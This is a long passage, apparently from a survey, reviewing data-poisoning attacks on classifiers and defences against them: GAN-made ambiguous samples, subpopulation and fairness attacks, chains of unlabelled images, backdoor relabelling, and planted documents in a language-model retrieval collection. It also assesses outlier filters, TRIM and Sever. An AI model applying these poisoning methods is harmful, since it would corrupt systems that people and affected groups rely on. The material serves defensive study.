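If the smaller neighbourhood has k members, the comparison exposes a tight cluster only when the cluster has between k/2 and k members. Gulciftci and Gursoy's default k is a tenth of the dataset. The poison in these tests made up a sixth or more of the data, so the default would be too small to expose it as a tight cluster, and their best results probably come from a larger k. A defender who does not know how much poison to expect could try several values of k, but each would add false alarms.

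A plain filter for label disagreement compares an example's label with the most common label around it. It would catch the cluster in the last row of the table, where both neighbourhoods contradict the planted label, but only if k is more than twice the size of the cluster. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a method of this type, which changes an example's label to the most common one among its neighbours if that label's share reaches a threshold between 50% and 100%. According to the paper, this should work best far from the boundary, where a genuine neighbourhood should have only one label. Like the vote in SecureLearn, the method fails against a cluster that fills the neighbourhood, and it may also give nearby genuine examples the wrong label.

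Using both kinds of filter together makes evasion harder. An attacker could avoid the proximity defence by scattering the planted samples across the invaded class, as its genuine examples are. But then each planted sample is outnumbered by the genuine examples around it, and a label vote can catch it, unless the attacker plants enough samples to outnumber the genuine ones.

### A generator with a setting for realism

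Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a model to produce ambiguous samples. It has three parts. A generator creates samples that carry a chosen label, a discriminator tries to tell them from genuine examples with that label, and a classifier learns from a mixture of both. The generator learns to maximise

α × realism + (1 − α) × damage

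where realism is how well it fools the discriminator and damage is the classifier's loss. At α = 1 it only imitates genuine data, and at α = 0 it ignores realism.

The first experiment used two slightly overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. At α = 1, the generated points matched the genuine points with the same label. At α = 0.2, they shifted into the region where the classes overlap but remained close to genuine points. At α = 0, the generator placed them far outside the data. The overlap is therefore the vulnerable region when the generated points have to look realistic. Without that restriction, a linear classifier is more vulnerable to outliers, as in the earlier attacks.

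Making the poison more realistic weakened the attack considerably in this simple example. The researchers report that the poison had very little effect on the boundary at any setting above zero.

Neural networks trained on images were more vulnerable. In one test, the classifier had to distinguish 3s from 5s, and the generator produced images labelled 5 that combined features of both digits. In another, the classifier had to distinguish sneakers from ankle boots, and the generated images resembled high-top sneakers or low-cut boots. The researchers note that some genuine images are just as hard to classify. They replaced genuine images with generated ones, then filtered the resulting dataset with one of the trusted-data detectors that Paudice and colleagues had recommended.

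At α = 0.1, error on the digits rose from 2.5% to just over 12% when generated images made up 40% of the training set, an extreme amount of poison. All the generated images were labeled 5, so four out of five images with that label were fake. The attack did less harm to the shoe classifier, even though that classifier had a higher error without poison, at 4.75%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on the shape of the problem as well as the overlap between the classes.

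With its threshold set to reject 5% of genuine digits, the filter rejected less than 5% of the generated ones at every setting from α = 0.1 upward, so it was worse than chance at singling out the poison. The generator had learned to avoid the sparse edges of the class, where genuine but unusual handwriting lies. A filter that checks whether an image's label disagrees with its neighbours' labels would also have trouble, because any image between two classes, poisoned or genuine, has neighbours with both labels.

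Much less poison was enough to cause one particular mistake. In a test with all ten digits and 10,000 training images, 4% poison raised the share of 3s that the classifier read as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. In the general attack with 20% poison, the gap in error between the clean and poisoned classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

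### Borderline and contested samples

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the area between classes is easy to influence. It studies backdoors, which make a model give a chosen answer to any input that contains a hidden pattern. The paper defines an ambiguous band halfway between two class centres, in the features that a neural network computes. Relabelling one sample in this band changed the model's parameters about ten times as much as relabelling an equally large sample from the interior of a class. In the paper's tests, relabelling five to ten samples was enough to make the model give the attacker's label to more than 95% of the band.

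This result seems to conflict with the earlier account of logistic loss, in which a mislabelled example deep inside the other class pulls at almost full strength and one on the boundary pulls at only half. The likely explanation is that few genuine examples lie in the band to counteract the pull. Because few genuine inputs fall there, overall accuracy could also remain almost unchanged.

Inputs that a model classifies with low confidence tend to be easier to poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* starts from this principle, and its difficulty score is most informative when the attacker uses very little poison. At 1% poison, attacks succeed so easily that the score hardly distinguishes one input from another.

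A label can also be ambiguous because a file's antivirus verdict conflicts with its features, as in the malware attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against 92% of the chosen files, using poison equal to 0.06% of the training data for each file. The defences mentioned earlier lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The average score on clean files, which combines missed malware and false alarms, never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

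The paper recommends checks that don't depend on a file's position in feature space. A defender can record where each file came from, limit the weight of groups of nearly identical files, and re-examine files whose antivirus verdicts conflict or suddenly change. These checks require more resources than a filter, but they use information about how the label arose, which a vote among neighbours cannot do.

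A defender can also compare samples with poison already found. Han and colleagues start with a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, then classify every other example by a vote among these, weighted by similarity. In tests on CIFAR-10 with subtly altered images aimed at a single input, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The method needs some confirmed poison to start with, which may be hard to get because people rarely spot altered images whose labels are correct.

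### Chains of unlabelled samples

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples, then trains on its more confident guesses as though they were real labels. Labels therefore spread from the labelled examples to similar ones. This works well if the classes form separate groups, because the spread stops at the gaps between them. *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, designed to move the boundary between classes into regions with little data.

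An attacker can fill the gap between two classes with added samples. Suppose labels spread only between samples at most 0.5 apart, and the classes are separated by a gap of 4. Seven evenly spaced samples across the gap are enough to carry a label from one class to the other. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) tested this idea with unlabelled images that change gradually from a labelled example of one class into a target image from another. A single added image near the boundary does not work, because the model gives it the correct label.

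Carlini attacked three leading methods on three image datasets. The attack gave the target the chosen label in 67% of trials when the chain made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when it made up 0.5%. Each combination of method, dataset and amount of poison had only eight trials, so differences between individual methods are uncertain. In a larger experiment with 1,600 shortened training runs, the attack succeeded 51% of the time, and the rate varied widely with the images chosen. Sometimes the label spread most of the way along the chain and then stopped.

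The more accurate methods were easier to attack. With 0.2% poison, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three leading methods, but rarely against four older ones, whose accuracies were about 60% at best. Carlini attributes this to better methods extracting more from the unlabelled data, including the poison. Extra labelled data often made a model both more accurate and safer. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, the success rate against one method fell from five in eight to one in eight, though against another it stayed at seven in eight.

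Neither kind of filter is well suited to this attack. A search for isolated examples finds nothing, because every image in the chain has close neighbours. A search for wrong labels has no supplied labels to check, and once the attack has worked, the guessed labels agree all along the chain. A person might notice that the simplest chains are blends of two photographs, but the attack also succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with more natural intermediate images, at 1% poison.

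One of the two ways Carlini found to expose the chain was to group images by pixel similarity. This put the poisoned images in a single large cluster, which the defender could remove. An attacker could defeat this method by slightly shifting or recolouring the images.

The second method tracks how the model's guesses change during training. If one example influences another, a change in the model's guess for the first should be followed by a similar change for the second. The defence records these changes after every pass through the data and measures the mismatch between each example's changes and those predicted from the five examples that best predict them. A genuine image usually depends on many others, while an image in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours. The mismatch averaged 0.02 for genuine images and stayed below 0.0002 for every poisoned one, so a threshold could separate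 them perfectly.

The method doubles training time because the defender must train once to find the poison and again without it. When an attack failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1% of the genuine images. The genuine images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which also follow one another closely, so removing them did not reduce accuracy. Carlini expects future attacks will probably defeat this defence too.

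## Errors concentrated in one class or group

When the errors that poison causes fall on one small group of inputs, an error rate averaged over all inputs can hide them.

Suppose the running example has a second feature and 1,000 genuine examples per class. The classes are still centred at −2 and +2 on the first feature and at 0 on the second, but ten of the right-class examples form a group centred at (−2, 6). They could be legitimate emails in a language that few users write. The idealised local learner misclassifies about 1% of this group. An attacker then adds 20 left-labelled examples in the same place. These outnumber the genuine ones two to one, so the group's error rises to nearly 100%. The group makes up 0.5% of inputs, so the average error rises from 2.3% to 2.8%.

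### Poisoning one subpopulation

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks that concentrate errors in one group of inputs on neural networks. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between indiscriminate and targeted ones, because the attacker aims at a whole type of input rather than a fixed list of known inputs.

The attacker in these experiments can add training examples but can't see the existing ones. They have separate data from the same source and know what type of model the defender uses. They train a network, use the features in the network's last layer to sort their data into 100 clusters, and choose one cluster. They add examples from that cluster to the training set, all with the same wrong label.

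Jagielski and colleagues measure the dose as the number of poisoned examples per genuine example in the cluster. They report target damage, which is the accuracy lost inside the cluster, and collateral damage, which is the accuracy lost everywhere else. The table gives both in percentage points at a dose of 1, averaged over the five most damaged clusters.

| Data and model | Accuracy before | Target damage | Collateral damage |
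|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces, only the last layer trained | 84.6% | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces, whole network trained | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB reviews, last layers trained | 88.9% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB reviews, whole network trained | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Adult census records, small network | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 |

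The large CIFAR-10 network was trained on 25,000 images, and the five clusters had about 180 images each, so the poisoning rate by the usual definition was about 0.7%. A 61.6-point drop in accuracy on 0.7% of the inputs lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point. Collateral damage lowers it by another 1.3 points. Overall accuracy therefore falls by under 2 points, even though the network misclassifies most images in the cluster.

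The boundary moves around the cluster because there are few genuine examples there to counteract the poison, and a large network can change its predictions for the cluster without changing many others. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn boundaries specific to each subpopulation, which would explain why the poison affected the large networks in the table more than the small ones.

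They also prove a limit for learners that choose each group's label from that group's examples alone. If n training examples come from k separate groups, some attack with at most n/k examples makes every such learner return its unpoisoned answer less than half the time. At least one group has no more than n/k examples, and adding an equal number with the opposite label leaves the learner with a tie. For 25,000 examples in 100 groups, 250 poisoned examples are enough. The limit assumes that nobody checks the data by hand. It also doesn't fully describe real networks, since no cluster fell to 0% accuracy even at a dose of 2.

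The figures in the table are close to a best case for the attacker, because they come from the five worst-hit clusters out of 100 (out of ten for the reviews). Target damage on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.6 points to about 16 when the researchers formed the clusters with a different type of network from the defender's.

Some attacks defined the target group by recorded attributes instead of clusters. In the Adult data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at a dose of 2. In a dataset of faces that the model had to label as male or female, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for the hardest-hit group, Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The largest loss for any group was exactly 40 points at all three doses, which suggests that the group had only five or ten test images.

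### Why a small group is not always an easy target

Rose and colleagues also attacked 2,736 demographic groups in the Adult data, and a group's size was again a poor predictor of how much poison it took to get half of its members misclassified. For example, two groups of women in clerical jobs were about the same size, and the clean classifier labeled everyone in both correctly. Getting half of the women misclassified took poison equal to 7% of the training data (about 1,100 examples) in the group the census recorded as "not in family", compared with 2% (about 310) in the group recorded as "unmarried".

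Because the classifier is linear, much of its resistance to poisoning comes from genuine examples outside the group. In one of the artificial datasets, Rose and colleagues pushed the classifier towards two different boundaries, both of which misclassified the chosen cluster. The boundary that had little effect on the other examples required 87 poisoned examples, and the other required 647.

Neighbours with the opposite label make an attack easier. The groups in the Adult experiment consisted of people with low incomes, and an attack generally needed less poison if many people with the same recorded attributes had high incomes. But the amount of poison needed varied widely even among groups with similar shares of high earners. A defender therefore can't find the exposed groups just by listing the small ones.

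### Attacks on the gap between groups

An attacker may instead want a classifier to treat two demographic groups differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) adapted the nested search that Biggio had earlier used against SVMs. They measured harm by dividing the share of the unprivileged group that gets the favourable answer by the share of the privileged group that gets it. If 40% of the unprivileged group and 60% of the privileged group get the favourable answer, the ratio is 0.67. Under a common rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

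The attacker searches for poison that makes the classifier more likely to give unprivileged people the unfavourable answer and privileged people the favourable one. In an example with two features, this poison tilts the decision boundary slightly. More privileged people then wrongly get the favourable answer and fewer wrongly get the unfavourable one, while the opposite happens in the unprivileged group. Because these changes partly cancel out, the tilt can widen the gap between the groups with little visible drop in overall accuracy.

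Solans and colleagues tested the attack on artificial datasets of 2,000 people and on COMPAS, a set of 6,167 criminal records from Florida used to predict rearrest within two years. The attack widened the gap between groups on both, with a modest loss of accuracy. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected the gap much less. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the attack on COMPAS became erratic above about 20% poison and lowered accuracy enough to be noticed. Decision trees and random forests were less affected than linear classifiers.

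The gap between groups is a poor measure of harm on its own. In the artificial data, the share of unprivileged people wrongly denied the favourable answer fell, but the gap widened because wrongful favourable answers to the privileged group rose by more.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) tests two other methods on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. The first, an anchoring attack, uses ambiguous samples. For example, it picks a man with an unfavourable label and adds poison with the same features but the favourable label. It also picks a woman with a favourable label and adds poison with her features but the unfavourable label. In one version, the attacker picks people with many similar neighbours, so that a shift in the boundary affects as many of those neighbours as possible. The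 second method searches for poison, favouring points that link the classifier's score to gender.

The search widened the gap most. Anchoring usually damaged accuracy less and ran much faster, because it doesn't calculate how the trained model would respond. An attack aimed only at accuracy again did badly at widening the gap. Mehrabi and colleagues report that both their methods mostly beat the one from Solans and colleagues, but the comparison may be unfair. When the older method calculates its objective, it relies on giving every unprivileged person a favourable label and every privileged person an unfavourable one, and the description of the comparison doesn't mention this step. Some of the tests used as much poison as clean data, far more than most attackers could add.

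### Fairness constraints can give poison more weight

One response to unequal errors is to train the classifier under a constraint that keeps error rates similar across groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that this can make poisoning more harmful. Their constraint, equalised odds, limits the difference in error rate between two groups among people with the same true label.

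The table shows the gap in error rate between Black and white people on COMPAS test data, averaged over 100 runs. A gap of 0.21 means the error rates differ by 21 percentage points for one of the labels. The poisoning rate is 10% in every row except the first. In the last two rows, the attacker only chooses which real records to add and keeps their true labels.

| Poison | No constraint | Gap limited to 0.1 in training | Limited to 0.01 | Limited to 0 |
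|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random records, labels flipped | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Records chosen to raise the error | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Records chosen to raise the error and the gap | – | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Without an attack, the constraint works as intended, and random wrong labels barely affect it. Under the last attack, the model required to equalise errors exactly in training had twice the error gap of the unconstrained model on new data.

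Most of the chosen records belonged to the smaller group and had that group's rarest label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clean records fall into that category, and the attacker adds 100 more whose features point to the opposite label. An unconstrained classifier can ignore the new records with little increase in its average loss. But it then gets at least half of the category wrong, which the constraint rules out unless the classifier errs about as often on the other group. A constrained classifier therefore has to fit some of the poison, make more mistakes on the larger group, or both.

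The measurements fit this account. The unconstrained model gave almost none of the poisoned records their assigned labels, whereas a model with the gap limited to 0.01 did so for about 20% of them at 10% poison and 40% at 20% poison. The smaller group lost more accuracy than the larger group in unconstrained models, but less in constrained ones.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary data. Chang and colleagues removed the hardest-to-classify records from the clean and test data, then made those records available to the attacker. The real COMPAS data already contain them. Even so, the results show how a rule that gives a small group more influence over the model also gives more influence to anyone who can add records to that group.

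### A class missing from the list

In the attacks above, at least a few genuine examples counteract the poison. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, studied a case with no such examples. The attacker adds examples of a class that isn't on the defender's list and labels them as one of the listed classes. An access control system could then learn to treat an unknown kind of intruder as an authorised person.

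The researchers removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 class labels and relabelled all the training images in that class as one of the other nine. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of hidden and target class, then repeated the experiment with ten classes from TinyImageNet, whose photographs are more varied.

| Dataset | Hidden-class images given the target label | Accuracy on listed classes, clean | Accuracy on listed classes, attacked |
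|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 77.2% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

A clean network also has to put the hidden images into one of nine classes. Averaged over all possible targets, it would send one ninth of them, or 11%, to the target class, so the attack accounts for most of the 93.4%. But if the hidden and target classes are similar, such as cats and dogs, a clean network might already send many of the hidden images to the target class.

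The target class expands into the region of the hidden class because no correctly labelled example lies there. Labelling the region as the target class therefore barely affects the network's performance on the clean data. Clean test data contain no examples of the hidden class either, so testing on them does not reveal the problem, even if error rates are calculated separately for each listed class.

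However, the attack used a lot of poison. With 5,000 images per class in CIFAR-10, the poisoning rate was 11%, and half of the images with the target label did not belong to that class. Yang and colleagues did not test smaller amounts. Less poison might be enough, since no correctly labeled images of the hidden class counteract it, but the network would also have fewer images to learn the hidden class from.

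They also propose a way to inspect a finished network without its training data. It searches for an image that the network classifies with confidence even though the network's internal features for that image don't resemble those of any listed class. A clean network shouldn't have many such images. The method scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means always ranking attacked networks as more suspicious than clean ones. Two detectors designed for hidden trigger patterns scored between 0.36 and 0.60. The comparison included only ten clean networks per dataset, so the scores are fairly uncertain.

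A defender who has the training data could look for poison by checking for separate clusters within a label. But a cluster could also be a legitimate subtype of the class, as Yang and colleagues point out. Discarding every separate cluster would remove rare but genuine examples along with the poison.

### When the filter harms the same group

Outlier filters can make this mistake too. Suppose the defender in the example at the start of this section discards any example more than 4 units from its class centre. The small group's examples lie about 7 units from the centre of their correct class, because most of that class is elsewhere, so the filter would discard the ones that are correctly labelled.

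| Situation | Error, small group | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no filter | 1% | 2.3% |
| 20 poisoned examples, no filter | nearly 100% | 2.8% |
| 20 poisoned examples, filter | 98% | 2.8% |
| No poison, filter | 98% | 2.8% |

The filter discards nearly all the poison, but also all ten genuine examples. The learner then relies on the nearest remaining examples, which mostly belong to the left class. The small group is no better off with the filter than under the attack without it, and the filter does the same harm when there is no attack.

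*Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) argues that what counts as normal tends to follow the majority's behaviour, so a detector may flag minorities much more often. Shekhar and Shah (2020), in *FairOD*, likewise consider it unjust to flag people for being in a minority when that is unrelated to wrongdoing.

Jagielski and colleagues tested activation clustering as a defence on the face classifier. The method groups training examples by their features inside the network and discards suspicious groups. It found all the poison but discarded 25.7% of the training data, about 1,800 images, to remove roughly 40 poisoned ones. Damage to the target group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and everyone else lost 3.8 points of accuracy. With the poison gone, the remaining damage probably came mostly from the loss of genuine images. The target group was small, though, so the 3.4-point difference may be a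 single test image.

A second method scores examples by how much they stand out in the network's features. It found 45% of the poison in the same test, and target damage rose to 29 points.

TRIM and Sever, which filter samples using errors and gradients, did better. The table shows target damage in points for four clusters of faces at a dose of 2.

| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
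| A | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| B | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| C | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| D | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average | 33 | 12 | 18 |

Both filters reduced the average damage considerably, so these results do not show that filtering generally harms the groups under attack. However, TRIM made the damage to cluster D slightly worse, and Jagielski and colleagues emphasise how inconsistent the results are. The researchers also gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples to look for, which a real defender would not know. On the movie reviews, TRIM helped little or not at all.

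TRIM can fail when the poison outnumbers the genuine examples in a group. In an artificial dataset with three groups of 20 examples, the researchers added 30 poisoned examples to one group. The first model fitted the poison in that group, so the genuine examples had larger errors and TRIM discarded them instead. The retrained model was even more biased than the first.

Shekhar and Shah offer evidence that an outlier detector can treat groups more equally without becoming less useful. Their detector aims to flag the same share of each group, choosing the riskiest cases within it. On artificial and real data, it detected outliers about as well as ordinary detectors, and sometimes better.

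Discarding the same share of every group is questionable when someone is poisoning the data, because the poison may all be aimed at one group. If that group has 100 genuine and 100 poisoned examples, a filter that discards 5% of every group removes at most ten of the poisoned ones.

### Planted documents and honest niche uploads

*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) suggests that some filters react to rarity rather than poison. It examined whether a filter could detect a coordinated batch of planted documents as they were uploaded to a collection from which a language model retrieves documents to answer questions. This task differs from training a classifier, but in both cases the filter must distinguish poison from legitimate data when a tight cluster appears in a thinly populated region.

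A classifier was trained on thousands of batches, with inputs describing how similar the documents in each batch were to one another and where they lay relative to a set of reference questions. As before, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Planted documents compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Established content in the collection | 1.00 |
| Honest niche uploads in the same region | 0.46 |

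The classifier got its perfect score entirely by learning that planted documents lay in less common regions, which is equally true of legitimate documents on unusual topics. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of all legitimate uploads, it flagged 4.2% of the attacks and 3.8% of the legitimate batches on unusual topics. Lowering the threshold would flag more of both at about the same rate.

The comparison is somewhat artificial because the researchers made the honest niche batches by taking real documents on one topic and moving their numerical representations into the region where an attack would lie. Real niche uploads might differ from planted ones in ways this procedure doesn't reproduce. Still, the result suggests that tests comparing poison only with typical clean data can mislead, because a filter can get a perfect score by discarding everything rare.

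Information from outside the documents was more useful. A detector that also recorded which questions retrieved each new cluster caught every attack, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It could do this because planted documents answered only the question they targeted, while legitimate uploads answered many. A legitimate document that few people search for could still be mistaken for an attack, and Pathak and Sharma note that an attacker could fake demand for planted documents by submitting questions.

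### How to measure concentrated damage

A defender can look for concentrated damage by training the same model with and without the filter and comparing the errors group by group on trusted data. The groups should include:

- every class
- recorded attributes and combinations of them, such as age band and gender
- regions of similar inputs, found by clustering trusted examples

The choice of features matters when an attack targets a cluster of similar samples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, attacks did an average of 18.7 points of damage to clusters of raw images and 32.7 points to clusters based on a network's last layer. A cluster that is too broad dilutes the measured damage. A 60-point loss in a group that makes up a quarter of a cluster appears as a 15-point loss across the whole cluster if the other samples are unaffected.

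For each group, the defender needs the error rate from both models, the number of test examples and the share of genuine training examples that the filter discarded. Measuring that share requires some training examples that the defender knows to be genuine. In the table for the small group, the filter removed both the poison and the group's genuine examples, but the group's error hardly changed, so error rates alone could suggest that the filter did nothing.

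Measuring the error rate in a small group also requires a large test set. If the true error rate is 10%, the measured rate is typically off by 3 percentage points with 100 test examples and by 9 with ten. A group that makes up 0.5% of inputs contributes 100 examples only if the test set has 20,000, so the defender may have to deliberately collect more examples from that group.

Searching many groups for the worst one creates false alarms. If 100 clusters each have 100 test examples and a true error rate of 14%, the worst will have a measured error rate of about 23% by chance. The defender can avoid this by using half of the test data to find suspicious clusters and the other half to measure their error rates.

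Measures of the gap between groups should be reported with each group's error rates, because a gap can close when the better-off group gets worse and can widen even while the worse-off group improves, as it did in Solans and colleagues' artificial data.

None of these figures can reveal a hidden class, because the test data contain no examples of it. A defender can partly compensate by adding test inputs that belong to none of the listed classes and checking whether the model confidently gives one kind of them the same label. This works only if the added inputs happen to include the kind the attacker chose.

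## Deep networks and language models

Unlike a linear classifier, a large neural network can bend its boundary around one outlier and leave the rest of the boundary almost unchanged. An outlier that ruins a linear classifier may therefore do little harm to a network's predictions on other inputs, even though the network learns the outlier's label.

Deep networks can fit even arbitrary labels. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues point out in *Witches' Brew* (2020) that an attacker with no restrictions could therefore get one chosen image misclassified by adding it to the training set with the wrong label.

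### Memorised examples and their surroundings

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) defines an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model predicts its training label when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. If the model predicts that label 95% of the time with the example and 20% without it, the score is 0.75. Typical examples score close to zero because the model can infer their labels from similar ones.

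Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary for good accuracy. Real data often contain many rare kinds of input, some represented by a single training example, and a model that does not fit that example will misclassify similar inputs. But training cannot distinguish a rare genuine example from a planted one, because nothing else in the data supports the label of either.

A memorised wrong label can also cause errors on nearby inputs. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model that fits wrong labels can do well on ordinary test inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The model misclassifies inputs in a small region around each mislabelled sample, and the attacker only has to move an input into the nearest such region.

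In the running example with one feature, suppose a learner gives each input the label of the nearest training example, so it fits every training point. Suppose also that some right-class examples, chosen at random, have the left label.

| Right-class examples | Wrong labels among them | Right-class inputs misclassified because of them | Right-class inputs within 0.1 of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
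| 100 | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | over 99% |

If 5% of the labels are wrong, adding data doesn't change the ordinary error, but it puts almost every input within reach of a wrong label. If the number of wrong labels stays at five as data is added, the ordinary error nearly disappears, but a quarter of the inputs are still within reach, and the problem would barely show up in tests on ordinary inputs. The table illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because a real network draws smoother boundaries than this learner and distances are larger in data with many features.

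### Early attacks on a network's overall accuracy

The nested search that Biggio and colleagues used against SVMs requires calculating how the trained weights shift when a poisoned example changes. A formula gives the answer for an SVM, but the calculation was too complex for a neural network. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by retracing the training updates in reverse order, without storing them all. They describe their method as the first of its kind that can target neural networks.

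The attack worked on small samples of MNIST but did little damage when the full dataset was used. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, retested it on 42,000 training images of all ten digits with a poisoning rate of 3%. A fully connected network lost 0.37 percentage points of accuracy, and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, lost 0.09. The attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours of computation, or about 90 days. In a separate test on 1s and 7s at the same poisoning rate, both this attack and the original attack on SVMs weakened as the training set grew. Tests on a few hundred or a thousand images can therefore greatly overestimate the danger to systems trained on more data.

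Their own attack trains a second network, the generator, to turn genuine images into poisoned ones that keep their original labels. The two networks train alternately. The generator changes its poison to raise the classifier's error, taking into account how the classifier will respond, and the classifier then trains on the result. The generator produces all the poison at once, so adding more doesn't make the attack take longer.

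With 3% poison, the two MNIST networks lost 1.50 and 1.11 points, which is more than before but still modest. The researchers had first trained the generator to reproduce genuine images. When they skipped that step, the poison looked less like real digits and the losses fell to 0.57 and 0.41 points.

Plain label flipping barely affected the MNIST networks. At a poisoning rate of 3%, it lowered their accuracy by 0.05 and 0.01 points, compared with 1.52 for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues also report losses of only 0.10 and 0.07 points at a rate of 100%, with one flipped example for every clean one. That result is hard to reconcile with their stated rule, which replaces each digit y with 10 − y. Under that rule, images of a 3 would be labelled 3 and 7 equally often, so the training data would not favour the correct label. The result would make sense if the wrong labels in this test were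 spread over many digits, because the correct label would then still be the most common one. We also can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the networks memorised the wrong labels.

### Poison that holds a network in a bad state

A year later the same researchers found a much stronger attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, split the problem in two. They first altered the parameters of a clean model directly to produce a bad one, with no poisoning involved. Then they looked for poison that would make training settle on that bad model. Training stops when the pulls of all the examples cancel, so the poison has to satisfy

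g(clean) + ε · g(poison) = 0

where each g is an average gradient at the bad model and ε is the poisoning rate. The search adjusts the poisoned images until the sum is as close to zero as it can get.

The table shows the accuracy lost to 3% poison, in percentage points. Both ResNets are much deeper than the MNIST networks.

| Dataset and model | 2017 attack | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
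| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.53 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 0.37 | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | – | 4.42 | 13.22 |

Networks had seemed robust partly because the earlier attacks were weak. A network can bend its decision boundary around one odd example, but that doesn't protect it from more than a thousand examples whose effects add up. Logistic regression still lost more than twice as much accuracy as either network on the same digits.

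Lu and colleagues also calculated how much poison it takes to reach a given bad model exactly. In logistic regression, the clean examples that a bad model misclassifies pull its weights inward, towards zero. To hold the weights in place, the poison has to pull outward just as hard. Only examples that the bad model classifies correctly pull outward, and the pull of each along the weights never exceeds 0.28. Moving such an example farther out eventually weakens its pull, because the model's confidence in the label becomes so high that the loss is almost flat. If the clean examples pull inward with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs about one poisoned example for every two clean ones, however extreme the features. With squared loss, an arbitrarily small share of poison can hold a least-squares model anywhere, provided the features are unbounded.

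For networks, the formula gives a minimum poisoning rate that may not be enough. Using its two-class version as a rule of thumb, the researchers estimated that their bad networks required rates between 98% and 248%. The bad convolutional network was 24.78 percentage points less accurate than the clean one, but poisoning at only 10% lowered accuracy by 20.10 points. A defender can't treat the threshold as a safe level of poison, because an attacker can do harm without reaching the exact bad model.

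### What clipping and filtering removed

Much of the damage depended on images that no camera or scanner could produce. In another test on MNIST, the researchers clipped the poison to the range of pixel values in the clean data. They also tried Sever, the filter for outlying gradients, and set it to discard as many examples as there were poisoned ones. The losses below are again for 3% poison.

| Model | No restriction or filter | Clipped | Sever | Clipped, then Sever |
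|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |

Clipping removed between 39% and 51% of the damage. Any defender can easily check pixel values, so the figures after clipping are the fairer measure of risk. The 13-point losses on photographs presumably also include images outside the normal range and would shrink under the same check.

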